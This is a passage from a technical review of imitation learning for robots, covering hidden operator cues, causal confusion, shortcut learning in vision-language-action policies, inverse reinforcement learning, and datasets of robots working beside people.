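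The evidence that task completion improved is weaker. The rise from 40% to 60% amounts to six trials, which could be chance. A policy that always chose the correct arm still failed in 12 of 30 trials. The experiment also covers only one task and one model. The result for arm choice is still convincing, because it is large and there was a clear reason to expect it.

Other work suggests that robots can learn more elaborate ways of looking. In *Vision in Action*, Xiong, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave a two-armed robot a neck that moves in six directions and showed the operator the scene as recorded by the robot's own camera. The policy learned from the demonstrations to search, track and focus, and it clearly outperformed baseline systems on three tasks in which objects blocked the view. In *HABIT*, Song, Jeong and colleagues (2026) apply a related rule to signals between people, requiring operators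 to react only to cues in the recording.

### When cloning can succeed despite a hidden cue

Some hidden cues do no harm. If an operator switches hands because one wrist is tired, and either hand can reach the block, a policy that switches at random will do just as well. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives the general condition under which hidden cues are harmless for a single action.

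Zhang and colleagues start from a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects, and delete the arrows that leave the action. Any statistical link that remains between the action and the outcome must come from shared causes. If some set of the policy's inputs, $Z$, accounts for this whole link, a policy that copies the operator's action probabilities given $Z$ will match the operator's results. They call such a set "π-backdoor admissible" and prove that without one, no method can guarantee the operator's results from the diagram alone, although the recorded probabilities can sometimes make it possible to match those results in a particular case.

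A tired wrist affects which hand the operator chooses but not whether the grasp works, so it creates no link between the two. The position of the block does create one, because it affects both and the images do not show it. The condition also explains why cloning is sound when the policy observes everything the operator used.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the failure with cars filmed by a drone. Drivers react to the tail light of the car in front, but the drone's camera does not capture the light. In a simplified version with yes-or-no variables, the driver earns an average reward of 1. A policy that perfectly reproduces her behaviour as recorded in the drone data earns 0.5.

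Robots take many actions in a row, and *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) extends the condition to sequences by checking each action, starting from the last. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) applies the condition to a simulated maze in which wind disturbs a compass. The condition selects position, joint angles and velocities as inputs and leaves out the compass.

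For teleoperated robots, the theory is more useful as a way of thinking than as a test. It requires a causal diagram, and nobody has a reliable one for a kitchen seen through three cameras. Developers cannot work out the diagram from the recordings alone, because the variable that matters is missing from them, so they have to ask what the operator knew.

### When the policy treats its own actions as evidence

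Sometimes the robot can discover the hidden fact during the task. *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes a sorting task with objects that look identical but weigh either 50 or 350 grams. A policy that receives both the commanded and the actual positions of the arm can infer the weight during the lift from the gap between them. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows why even a policy with a memory may fail to correct its initial guess later in the task.

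In the demonstrations, the operator's actions carry information about what she knows. If she reaches left, the block is on the left. A network that receives the episode history learns to use this pattern because it holds throughout the training data. When the policy runs alone, the earlier actions in the history are its own guesses, but the network still treats them as if they came from an operator who knew where the block was.

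Ortega and colleagues illustrate this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows the location $\theta$ always opens the right box. After she opens box 1, an observer can be sure that the prize was there, so $P(\theta = 1 \mid a = 1) = 1$. If the policy opened box 1 on a guess, the choice says nothing about the prize, and the correct value is

$$P(\theta = 1 \mid \mathrm{do}(a = 1)) = P(\theta = 1) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

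The notation $\mathrm{do}(a)$ marks an action that the policy itself took without knowing $\theta$. A sequence model trained only to predict the recorded data uses the first formula in both situations. Ortega and colleagues call the resulting error a self-delusion.

Their second example shows how the error survives contrary evidence. A slot machine has five levers. The best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which is best, pulls it 60% of the time and pulls each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose the policy pulls a lever and gets nothing. Compared with any other lever, the odds that this one is best should change by a factor of

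$$\frac{0.25}{0.75} = \frac{1}{3}, \qquad \text{but the deluded calculation gives} \qquad \frac{0.6}{0.1}\times\frac{0.25}{0.75} = 2.$$

The failed pull doubles the odds in favour of the lever that failed, because the calculation wrongly counts the pull as the expert's advice and multiplies the odds by an extra factor of 6. Two of the three published runs with this error settled mostly on a wrong lever, while all three runs with the correct calculation ended mostly on the best one. The error is larger when the expert is more reliable. If she chose the best lever 90% of the time, a failed pull would multiply the odds by 12 instead of 2.

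The equivalent for the two-armed robot would be to close its left gripper on nothing and then try the left again. The policy might not need a record of its past commands to do this, because the current image shows which arm is already stretched out, and in the demonstrations the left arm was stretched out only when the block was on the left. Applying the theory to manipulation in this way is an inference that AGIBOT's experiment did not test.

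In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022), Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues found the same pattern in larger experiments. On a slot machine with five levers, small changes in the reliability of the expert or the feedback determined whether a cloned policy eventually matched the expert or repeated its first guess for 2,000 steps. They also trained simulated walking robots to run at a target speed that only the expert knew. The cloned policy performed worse on average when it received the last five time steps as well as the current one, even though the history contained useful information.

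More demonstrations do not solve this. Once the policy departs from the recorded action, the rest of the recording no longer shows what would have happened. Ortega and colleagues point out that this holds even for a dataset containing every possible sequence. They propose letting the policy act during training while the expert indicates what she would have done at each point. Swamy and colleagues prove that training on the policy's own runs can close the long-run gap to the expert if the history eventually reveals the hidden variable and the policy can recover from early mistakes. The corresponding bound for cloning sums the errors over the whole episode, including the first guesses, and in some tasks the clone performs about as badly as the bound allows.

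The proviso about history is hard to meet. *RAIL* (2026) reports experiments in four simulated environments where standard imitation methods failed when the teacher had information that the student lacked. These methods included DAgger, in which the teacher labels situations that the student has reached. All the methods came close to the teacher's performance once the teacher and student had the same information. A teacher who already knows where the block is will label "reach left" as correct, never "lean over and look", so the student may never find out where the block is.

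*Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022) trains a separate model to infer the hidden variable, first from the expert's recordings and then while the policy runs. This method outperformed plain cloning on simulated control problems. Ortega and colleagues expect the delusion to have little effect when the observations are rich enough to identify the situation, which is another reason to have the robot look before committing to an action.

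### Matching the operator's display to the policy's inputs

A mismatch can also arise when the operator sees the whole scene, if her display draws her attention to features that the policy receives in another form or not at all. *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (Yamaguchi, Kamiguchi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 18 novices and four experts who steered a simulated robot hand to put a mug in a box. Six novices saw the hand in its real shape. The others saw only dots at the fingertips and joints, with either all the dots highlighted or only those on the thumb and index finger.

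The researchers then trained two kinds of policy on samples of 100 successful demonstrations from each group. One received the hand's joint readings and a cloud of 512 points measured on the scene's surfaces. The other received the positions of the hand's dots and of two points on the mug. The table gives the share of test episodes in which each policy placed the mug within 400 steps, or 20 seconds.

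| Who saw what | Successful demonstrations | Policy with point cloud | Policy with dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices, real hand | 320 of 600 | 47.7% | 56.3% |
| Novices, all dots highlighted | 352 of 600 | 54.0% | 53.7% |
| Novices, thumb and index finger highlighted | 441 of 600 | 46.3% | 57.3% |
| Experts, real hand | 360 of 400 | 62.0% | 70.0% |

Highlighting the thumb and index finger produced the most successful novice demonstrations. Those demonstrations trained the weakest policy when the input was the point cloud, but the strongest, by only one point, when the input was the dots. The best display for training therefore depended on the policy's inputs, and a company could not have chosen it from operators' success rates alone.

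The study does not support the rule that operators should see exactly what the policy receives. When trained on data from novices who saw all the dots, the policy that received the dots did no better than the one that didn't, but it did almost nine points better when the data came from novices who had never seen them. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that highlighting every dot overloaded the operators who saw them all, and who reported the highest mental demand. With six people per display, individual differences could also explain part of the pattern. The two policies also had different network designs, and an idealised detector located the mug for the one that received the dots. On a physical robot, point-cloud policies trained on the four sets of data each succeeded in five to seven of ten trials, which is too close to rank them.

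### Flawless recordings without grounds for the decision

In AGIBOT's first protocol, a good demonstration shows the robot reaching straight for the block with the correct hand. Someone reviewing for success, smoothness and speed would probably prefer it to a slower one in which the robot searches for the block first. Video from a camera beside the robot can make the problem harder to notice, because the reviewer, like the operator, can then see the block and finds the choice of hand reasonable.

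A better review would use only the policy's inputs. The reviewer could stop the recording just before the operator commits to a hand and try to predict which one she will use. Developers could automate this by training a small network to make the prediction and testing it on recordings it has not seen. Weihs and colleagues train a similar network for a different purpose. Where it cannot reproduce the teacher's action from the student's observations, their method gives less weight to imitation and more to reward. Here, poor predictions would show which moments in the recordings to examine, but someone would still have to find out whether the operator knew something important or chose that hand for a minor reason, such as a tired wrist.

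Even this check could miss rare reasons for caution. Suppose an operator carries a cup past a bystander and slows down in one demonstration out of ten, each time because a colleague has told her that the tea is hot. The robot records no sound, and the images look the same as with cold tea. A network that always predicts normal speed is right 90% of the time, so the check doesn't flag a problem. The cloned policy slows down in about one run in ten whether or not the tea is hot, so it carries hot tea at normal speed about nine times out of ten. To prevent this, the developer has to learn about the warning from the operator and add it to the policy's inputs, for example by including "the tea is hot" in the instruction.

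## How policies learn the wrong cue for the right action

A recording can also contain cues that the operator did not act on. Suppose an operator stops the cup because someone is reaching for the shelf. The images show the reaching hand, but they also show the wallpaper, the person's yellow jacket and the robot's own arm. If the jacket appears in every demonstration with a stop, it predicts the stop as well as the hand does, and the training objective does not favor the hand. Causal confusion means learning to act on a cue like the jacket, which accompanied the operator's action but was not the reason for it. The policy behaves well as long as the cue and the reason occur together.

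### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the best-known example. A camera inside a car films the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network trained on these images can predict braking almost perfectly from the light. When the network drives, however, the light comes on only if the network brakes, and the network brakes only if the light is on, so it doesn't brake for a pedestrian. A second network, trained with the dashboard masked out, drives better despite having less information, because it has to learn to brake in response to the pedestrian.

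The usual check on a trained network doesn't detect this problem. Developers test how well the network predicts recordings held back from training, but the driver controlled the light in those recordings too. Engineers had already noticed that driving networks sometimes got worse when they received past frames as well as the current one. De Haan and colleagues cite figures from an earlier experiment in a driving simulator. A network that also received the car's past positions predicted held-out driving better than one that didn't (a perplexity of 0.83 against 0.99, where lower is better). But when it drove, it covered about half the distance and averaged 6.5 collisions against 3.4, although the collision counts varied widely.

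"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" deliberately produced the same effect in two simulated control problems and three Atari games by adding the previous action to the input. In Pong, the previous action appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. The policy trained with the number predicted held-out play better than the one trained without it, but scored lower when it played the game.

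Their remedy treats the reasons for the expert's actions as an unknown to be found by experiment. Suppose the observation $x$ consists of $n$ separate factors, such as the position of the ball or the number in the corner. Each factor either influences the expert or does not, which gives $2^n$ possible causal graphs. A list $G$ of ones and zeros represents each graph, and a single network learns a policy for all of them:

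$$\pi_G(x) = f_\phi([x \odot G,\; G]).$$

The multiplication $\odot$ zeroes out every factor that the graph $G$ marks as irrelevant. Training draws $G$ at random, so the network is trained to act on many different subsets of the factors. The method then chooses between the graphs by intervention, either by running the policies in the environment and using their scores to decide which factors to keep, or by asking an expert what to do in the situations where the policies disagree most.

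With 30 factors, as in Pong, there are about a billion graphs. The method doesn't have to try them all because it estimates each factor's contribution separately. On the two control problems it found the right factors within tens of episodes, and in Pong it kept the ball and the paddles and discarded the number. Asking an expert did not work in the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues attribute this to agreement with an expert being an imperfect stand-in for the score.

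The diagnosis has held up better than the remedy. De Haan and colleagues tested the remedy only in fairly simple synthetic settings, and it depends on splitting the observation cleanly into factors, which nobody can yet do reliably for a cluttered kitchen. A year later, another group could not run the method on two of six simulated robots because those robots' observations had too many dimensions.

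### Copying the previous action

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) focuses on one especially common cue, the expert's own previous action. People move smoothly, so an operator's action a fiftieth of a second ago is an excellent predictor of her current one. Suppose she holds the cup still for four seconds while someone passes and then moves it for eight. If the only choice is between waiting and moving, the rule "repeat the last action" fits all but one of the 600 steps. But a robot that followed this rule would never start moving if it was waiting, or stop for anyone if it was already moving.

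A policy can learn to copy the previous action whenever its inputs reveal that action, and two successive images are usually enough. Wen and colleagues tested for this in six simulated robots, including a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker. Each policy received the joint positions from the last two time steps. They trained a small network to predict each action from the nine before it, once on the expert's runs and once on the cloned policy's. The clone's actions were more predictable than the expert's in all six cases, and for the hopper the prediction error was about one-eighth as large. Clones tended to earn less reward the more their predictability exceeded the expert's, and some simulated cheetahs never moved from their resting position.

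To counter this, they trained a second network, the adversary, to reconstruct the previous action from the policy's internal features, and trained the policy to make that reconstruction fail. The adversary also receives the current action. Otherwise, the policy would have to discard everything that two successive actions have in common, including much of the information it needs to act.

The full method raised the average reward from 293 to 1,086 for the hopper, whose expert earned 1,780, and from 592 to 1,296 for the walker, whose expert earned 2,428. A simpler version that added only the adversary predicted the hopper expert's held-out actions about ten times worse than plain cloning but still earned more than twice the reward. For policies that work from images, Wen and colleagues reported no significant improvement and called the problem open.

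### Later tests of long histories

Many developers responded by giving policies little or no history, which removes the copied action along with useful memories. Whether current policies need this protection is less clear. Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, repeated the measurement on diffusion policies, which build a movement from random numbers much as π0.7's action expert does. They again trained a small network, this time to predict each action from only the one before it, and compared its error on the demonstrations with its error on the policy's own rollouts:

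$$\text{predictability ratio} = \frac{\epsilon_{\text{demonstrations}}}{\epsilon_{\text{rollouts}}}.$$

A ratio above 1 means the policy's actions follow from its previous ones more closely than the operator's did. Older policies, which output a single best guess, scored above 1 on three simulated manipulation tasks, as the copycat account predicts. The diffusion policies scored below 1 by a factor of 10 to 100. Torne and colleagues conclude that these policies make too little use of past actions. The ratio measures only movements, not the inputs that led to them, so a policy that switches erratically between two good strategies would also score low.

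Their remedy, almost the reverse of the earlier one, is to make the policy predict its past actions as well as its future ones. They tested it on four real tasks that require memory, such as replacing one mug with another without confusing the two. Policies trained this way succeeded in 70% of trials on average, compared with 15% for policies without history. Policies that received the history but did not have to predict past actions almost always failed on three of the four tasks.

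In *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (2026), Agarwal, Wei and colleagues at MIT questioned whether long histories are so fragile. They trained nearly 200 policies with different histories, network designs and amounts of data. With a suitable network, simply lengthening the history did little or no harm on several tasks. Performance fell mainly where data were scarce and the movement was delicate. One task required the robot to push a block to the centre of a table and later return it to its starting side. On the smallest dataset, policies with long histories mostly failed at the pushing, but when they succeeded they usually remembered the side.

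Agarwal and colleagues also found that the network design used by Torne and colleagues failed badly in many of their tests, which could explain the earlier pessimism. When they reproduced the past-action method, part of its success came from the separate choice to freeze the image-processing part of the network during training. They mainly measured task success, so their results don't show which cues the policies used, and they note that rigorous work on causal confusion in diffusion policies is still missing. The risk of the copycat problem now seems to depend on the network, the task and the amount of data.

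### When the scene replaces the instruction

In a newer version of the problem, VLAs take their cue from the scene instead of the user's words. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied three VLAs on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated manipulation tasks. They first removed the instruction, then built LIBERO-CF, a benchmark of 50 tasks that keep the familiar scene layouts but ask for something different and still feasible, such as moving an object that had only ever been in the background.

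| Model | Original task, with instruction | Original task, no instruction | New instruction: did the new task | New instruction: did the old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.1% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 51.7% | 13.2% | 60.9% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 18.5% | 9.6% | 45.0% |

If a robot has learned only one task in a scene, doing that task without an instruction is reasonable. In the one group of LIBERO tasks where the scene stays the same and only the instruction changes, success without an instruction dropped to about 10% or less for all three models. It is a problem when the user asks for a different task and the robot still does the old one. π0.5 did the old task more than four times as often as the one it was asked to do.

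This is an alignment failure because the robot competently performs the wrong task. For example, a user asks it to leave the tea and fetch the sugar, and it neatly puts the tea on the shelf. Clumsiness would instead produce missed grasps and dropped objects. Fang and colleagues supported this reading with a further test, in which they removed the old task's object from some of the scenes and gave the same new instructions. π0.5's success rose from 24.4% to 54.4%, so in many of the earlier failures it had the skill and could follow the instruction, but the presence of the familiar object led it to do the old task. Some clumsiness remains. Across the benchmark, π0.5 touched the right object in 30.8% of runs but finished the task in only 13.2%.

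The benchmark is simulated, and its models were fine-tuned on only a few tasks per scene, the condition most likely to produce this failure. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often a VLA with more varied training would ignore an instruction. π0.7's much better results with reversed instructions suggest that broader training helps. The failure also occurs on physical robots. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of one task per scene and one demonstration of each alternative. When they asked for the left or the right of three identical cups, the robot reached for the correct one in 20% and 30% of trials, respectively.

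### How fragmented datasets create the cue

The cause is largely how people collect robot data. One laboratory sets up a table, fixes the cameras in place and records a few tasks hundreds of times, and another does the same with a different table and different tasks. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) examined 27 collections pooled in Open X-Embodiment. Each had far less visual variety than ordinary image datasets, and the collections barely overlapped. The background therefore identifies the collection, which narrows down the task. When told to put a spoon on a towel in a simulated scene, three policies trained on the pooled data all went to pick up a Coke can, a task that occurs only in a different collection.

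They also derive how strong the misleading link is in a simple case. Let $u$ stand for what the action should depend on, such as the object and the instruction, and $v$ for something irrelevant, such as the camera's viewpoint. Suppose there are two collections of equal size that share no values of either, and that $u$ and $v$ are independent within each. Then

$$\frac{2\,I(u,v)}{H(u)+H(v)} = \frac{4}{C+4},$$

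where $I$ is the information that $u$ and $v$ carry about each other, $H$ is entropy (a measure of variety in bits), and $C$ adds up the entropies of $u$ and $v$ inside the two collections. If each collection has one task and one viewpoint, $C=0$ and the ratio is 1, so the viewpoint reveals the task completely. With four equally common tasks and four viewpoints in each, every entropy is 2 bits, $C=8$ and the ratio falls to a third.

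Even then, the viewpoint reveals which collection a scene comes from. Only overlap between the collections removes that clue, for example when both laboratories record the same tasks from the same viewpoints in the same proportions. The formula describes the data, not what a network will learn from them, but controlled experiments on three kinds of policy agreed with it. More variety inside each collection and smaller gaps between collections generally reduced reliance on the viewpoint.

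Adding variety to the demonstrations can make a policy worse if the variety is tied to the task. When Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave each task its own viewpoint, one small VLA's success on new combinations of task and viewpoint dropped to zero. By the same reasoning, a policy could learn caution from the wrong cue, though nobody appears to have tested this. If one laboratory records all the demonstrations with a bystander and the others record empty rooms, the first laboratory's furniture predicts when the robot keeps its distance as well as the bystander does.

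### Collecting and editing data to separate cue from reason

The most direct remedy is to record the missing combinations, and a few may be enough. Xing and colleagues fine-tuned π0 on two objects, each filmed from a different viewpoint. When they swapped the viewpoints, the robot succeeded in 20% of trials and often went for the wrong object. Adding demonstrations of a third object from both viewpoints raised success to 75%, and the robot no longer went for the wrong object in these trials, even though the new data included neither of the missing pairs. Generating the missing viewpoints with an image model took less work and raised success to 55%.

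Fang and colleagues found a similar result for instructions. They trained π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of each scene's main task, plus zero, one or two demonstrations of each of four other tasks. On those four tasks, it succeeded in 3 of 40 trials with no demonstrations, 8 with one each and 22 with two each. The samples are small, but recording two extra demonstrations per task takes little work.

Adding more of the same data helps much less. In *Perturbot*, Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned π0.5 to put a named object into a named container and tested each version on the same 50 real layouts. They also ran two sets of 50 trials to test whether the robot followed wrong cues. In one set, an object near the wrist camera could distract the robot from the one named in the instruction. In the other, they made the gripper close on nothing and checked whether the robot still lifted its arm,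 since in successful demonstrations the arm always lifts after the gripper closes.

| Training data | Success | Chose the distracting object | Lifted an empty gripper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary demonstrations | 42% | 68% | 82% |
| Twice as many demonstrations | 48% | 66% | 80% |
| Ordinary, without the wrist camera | 26% | 12% | 88% |
| Added distractors in wrist images | 52% | 36% | 80% |
| Added detailed captions | 54% | 62% | 78% |
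| Added random and failed movements | 56% | 64% | 44% |
| All three additions | 84% | 20% | 24% |

The first addition edits extra objects into the wrist camera's images, keeping them out of the gripper's path so that the recorded movement remains correct. The captions describe each segment in detail, including which hand grasps which mug and where. The last addition cuts recordings of random motion and failed attempts into segments and labels each with what the robot actually did, such as moving an empty gripper to the left. Each addition mainly reduced the error it targeted. The 42-point rise in success is well outside the margins of error of 10 to 14 points, but the 6-point rise from doubling the data is within them.

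Removing the wrist camera shows why it is not enough to count how often a distraction succeeds. The policy without it rarely chose the distracting object, but in a separate test it found the object it was asked for in only 48% of trials, against 90% for the policy with all three additions. Liu and colleagues therefore propose a score that needs no robot time. It combines $R$, how much the predicted action changes after an edit that should not matter, with $S$, the share of the required change that the policy makes after an edit that should:

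$$\text{score} = \frac{2S(1-R)}{S+(1-R)}.$$

A policy that ignores an input has $R=0$ but also $S=0$, so it scores zero. Across 36 trained policies, the score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with avoiding errors in the wrong-cue trials, compared with 0.31 for ordinary task success.

These edits need care around people, because the added distractors train the policy to carry on when something unexpected appears beside the gripper. That is the right response to a stray cup but not to a hand. Liu and colleagues reject edits that would call for a different movement, but this works only if whoever prepares the images recognises such cases. Relabelling a recording accurately also cannot add behaviour that it doesn't contain, such as the second attempt that should have followed a failed grasp.

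### Recording what the operator attended to

Another group of remedies records some information about the operator's reasons along with her actions. An eye tracker can do this with little extra effort from her. In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) recorded where people looked while playing Atari games or driving a simulated car. They used the gaze data only during training, to penalise the network when its strongest internal responses fell on other parts of the image, so the trained policy needs no eye tracker.

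Compared with plain cloning, scores rose by an average of 13% over 15 ordinary games and by 27% when the previous action appeared on the screen as a distraction. The paper's headline figure of 179% compares this improvement with those of other methods. In the driving simulator, the driving score rose by about 8 points on both familiar and unfamiliar routes. No one has yet tried the method on a teleoperated robot, where gaze may be harder to record. The method also does not address the copycat problem, because gaze shows which part of an image mattered but not which moment.

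Operators can also state their reasons directly. In Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues' *CIVIL* (2025), the operator puts printed markers on the objects that matter and names those objects aloud while steering the arm with a joystick. Software then blacks out the rest of each image, and the policy learns from what is left. The robot will see whole images when it is used, so a second network learns to extract the same features from the unmasked images. The markers and spoken comments are needed only for training.

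In one real-world task, the robot had to press a red button that always had a yellow cup behind it during training. Dai and colleagues' method outperformed two alternatives in this and three other tasks, with 10 to 20 demonstrations each, most clearly when the object was in a new position. They also asked ten students to teach the robot to put a cup under a coffee machine, with five minutes for each way of teaching. The policies did better when the students used part of that time for markers and explanations than when they used all of it for demonstrations.

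The weakness is that the operator has to know what she is attending to. If she marks the cup and the shelf but doesn't mention the colleague standing between them, the software blacks out the colleague. The policy would then learn the detour around the colleague from images that don't show her, so missing information would replace the wrong cue as the problem.

### Counterfactual action guidance

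The last remedy leaves the trained VLA as it is and corrects its output while the robot runs. Fang and colleagues compute two predictions from the same images, $a_{\text{cond}}$ with the instruction and $a_{\text{uncond}}$ without it. The difference between them estimates what the words contribute, and counterfactual action guidance enlarges it:

$$a_{\text{CAG}} = a_{\text{uncond}} + \omega\,(a_{\text{cond}} - a_{\text{uncond}}).$$

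With $\omega = 1$, the result is the ordinary prediction. Suppose the familiar object is on the right and the requested one is on the left. The policy would move the gripper 10 centimetres to the right without an instruction but only 4 with one, so the instruction shifts the movement 6 centimetres to the left. At $\omega = 1.5$, the value used for π0.5, the shift grows to 9 centimetres and the gripper moves 1 centimetre to the right. At $\omega = 3$, the value for OpenVLA-OFT, the gripper moves 8 centimetres to the left. With larger values, the policy follows the instruction more closely but moves less accurately.

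The prediction without an instruction can come from the same VLA with the text removed, or from a separate policy trained on images alone. With the separate policy, π0.5's success rate on the new task in LIBERO-CF rose from 13.2% to 21.7%, and the share of runs in which it did the old task fell from 60.9% to 36.2%, though it still did the old task more often than the new one. On the real robot, success rose by 17.2 percentage points on average. Guidance also helped when combined with extra data. With two demonstrations for each of the four rarely demonstrated tasks, it raised the number of successes in 40 trials from 22 to 30.

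The method can't supply a skill that the policy lacks. It also slowed each prediction from 80 milliseconds to about 133, so the robot acts on slightly older images. It strengthens only what the instruction changes. If both predictions contain the same detour around a bystander, the detour cancels out of the difference between them but stays in the final movement. Where the predictions differ, the formula can send the arm along a path that neither contained, and it doesn't check whether someone is in the way.

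## Which values the demonstrations carry and which they leave out

If the operator acts only on what the robot's cameras show, and the policy learns the right cues, the robot slows the cup when a hand reaches for the shelf. But the recording doesn't contain the reason slowing down was right, and that reason determines what the robot should do with a knife instead of a cup, or near a toddler instead of an adult.

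### Why actions do not reveal values

An operator who carries a hot drink past a bystander in a wide arc may want to avoid burning the bystander or to get the demonstration accepted, or she may have misjudged the depth in her headset. Changing the circumstances would distinguish some of these explanations. Someone worried about burns might take a shorter path with an empty cup, and someone who misjudged the depth would take one with a better headset. But even unlimited variations would not establish which explanation is correct.

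Inverse reinforcement learning is meant to infer a goal from behaviour, with the goal written as a reward function that scores actions or outcomes. Ng and Russell pointed out in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000) that many reward functions fit the same behaviour, even if the person never makes a mistake. A reward of zero for everything always fits, because every action is then equally good. They added criteria for choosing among the candidates, such as favouring reward functions that score the observed actions well above the next best ones.

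Real operators do make mistakes, which adds a second unknown. A common model assumes that people choose better options more often, with a reliability $\beta$:

$$\frac{P(\text{wide})}{P(\text{close})} = e^{\beta\,(R_{\text{wide}} - R_{\text{close}})}.$$

If the operator takes the wide path 80% of the time, the odds are 4 to 1, so $\beta$ times the difference in reward must equal $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$. A difference of 1.39 with $\beta = 1$ fits. So does a difference of 0.139 with $\beta = 10$, which describes someone who acts reliably on a weak preference. A difference of −1.39 with $\beta = -1$ also fits, and describes someone who wants to pass close to people but tends to do the opposite. More recordings would make the 80% estimate more precise but would not help distinguish between these explanations.

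Most people would dismiss the last explanation because they know what people are like. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Armstrong and Mindermann prove that a preference for simple explanations cannot replace this knowledge. They describe behaviour as the output of a "planner", a procedure that turns a reward function into actions, including any mistakes. Some useless explanations are about as simple as any that fit the behaviour. One is that the operator wanted to do exactly what she did, and another is that she wants nothing and just moves this way. A true account of her values and mistakes is probably more complex, because it contains information that her behaviour lacks.

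An observer therefore has to make assumptions about which movements are mistakes. The annotators who mark failed grasps in the π0.7 data make such an assumption, and few people would dispute it. It is harder to decide how close the robot can come to a bystander before the movement counts as a mistake.

### Copying conduct and inferring goals

Behaviour cloning avoids the problem by reproducing the wide arc without inferring its purpose. Operators follow many rules that nobody has written down, such as not carrying tea over an open laptop, and a good copy will follow them too in similar scenes. A cloned policy also stays close to what people did, whereas a robot that maximises a wrongly inferred goal may not. For example, if the inferred goal is only to maximise distance from people, the robot's best plan is to carry the cup to the far corner and leave it there.

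Inferring the operators' goals could help in situations they never met, such as π0.7's move to heavier arms. A policy that copies the operators' 20-centimetre clearance from bystanders will keep that distance with a heavier arm, while a planner that aims to avoid injury could work out that the arm needs more room. The planner could also leave out movements that don't serve the goal, such as an operator's overshoot caused by slow video. People can also read an explicit goal and object to it before the robot moves.

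For familiar tasks in a familiar room, copying the operator seems safer, because a robot pursuing a wrong goal can do more damage than one that copies imperfectly. This advantage shrinks as the robot encounters new objects and people. A cloned policy still produces some action in every new scene, so its training determines which parts of the operator's conduct carry over, whether or not anyone has considered the question. Developers have to run experiments to find out which parts do.

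### HABIT and demonstrations with a person present

For the HABIT dataset, Song and colleagues recorded 10,563 episodes (about 164 hours) in which a person shares a workspace with two teleoperated arms. In a third of the 60 tasks, the person and the robot do a job together. In another third they work side by side, and in the rest the person directs the robot, mostly by pointing.

They fine-tuned π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6 on about 200 episodes for each of six tasks. For the four tasks that a robot can do alone, they also trained both models on a similar number of demonstrations that the same operator recorded with nobody there. They ran 20 trials per condition with a person present. A trial counted as a success only if the robot did its part correctly and never touched the person or anything the person was holding.

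Both models did better overall when trained with a person present. The gains were largest in the side-by-side tasks, where collisions fell sharply. For π0.5, the two kinds of data gave similar results on the donut-fetching task, because the instruction already specified which donut to take. The table covers only the policies trained with a person present.

| Task | π0.5 success | Measure of conduct | π0.5 | GR00T N1.6 |
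|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting dishes so the person can lay a napkin | 95% | Delay after the person's step | 4.6 s | 7.6 s |
| Dusting a shelf that the person clears | 45% | Delay after the person's step | 2.5 s | 4.4 s |
| Sorting waste side by side | 65% | Retreated in a conflict | 43 of 43 | 89% of 47 |
| Packing boxes side by side | 85% | Retreated in a conflict | 49 of 49 | 95% of 63 |
| Fetching the donut that the person points to | 95% | Response to pointing | 7.1 s | 9.9 s |
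| Putting bread in the container pointed to | 70% | Response to pointing | 3.0 s | 6.4 s |

A conflict here means that the person's arm entered the robot's working area while the robot was acting. π0.5 retreated in all 92 conflicts counted, although the count excluded anything after a trial's first failure. If the conflicts were independent, this result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%. That is good for an experiment, but not reassuring for a kitchen with dozens of conflicts a day.

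The operators' instructions may have mattered as much as the person's presence. During development, Song and colleagues noticed that the policy often collided when operators had merely paused near the person, but learned to yield when they told operators to pull the arms back decisively. They report this as an observation and give no collision rates for the two versions.

Pausing and retreating are both careful ways to operate the robot, so the difference lies in what the policy could learn from them. A paused arm is still in the way, and a pause may be harder to copy than a retreat. The policies in AGIBOT's detour experiment also reproduced the operators' detours more faithfully than their pauses. The main comparison can't separate the effect of a person's presence from the effect of the retreat rule, because the demonstrations without a person also contain no retreats. A third set of demonstrations,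 with a person present but no rule about retreating, would show how much the rule contributes.

Pointing caused a similar problem. Policies began to move as soon as they received the instruction, before the person had pointed at anything. To prevent this, the team varied how long the person waited before pointing. For the bread task, they recorded equal numbers of episodes with no wait and with waits of 1–5, 5–10, 10–20 and 20–30 seconds, so that the instruction alone would not indicate when to start moving.

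As a side effect of this fix, the policy trained only on these data waited for a pointing hand when no person was present, even though the instruction said which container to use. Adding the demonstrations recorded without a person solved the problem and gave the highest success rates both with and without someone there. The operators knew that waiting makes sense only if someone is there to point, but the first dataset didn't show this because a person was present in every demonstration.

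Yielding held up fairly well with new people. π0.5's average success rate fell from 75.8% to 65.0% with unfamiliar clothing colours and to 64.2% with unfamiliar body shapes, mainly because the robot handled objects less well. When two people took turns at the table, it avoided a collision in 44 of 46 conflicts. Both collisions happened when the two people moved at once, which never occurs in the training data.

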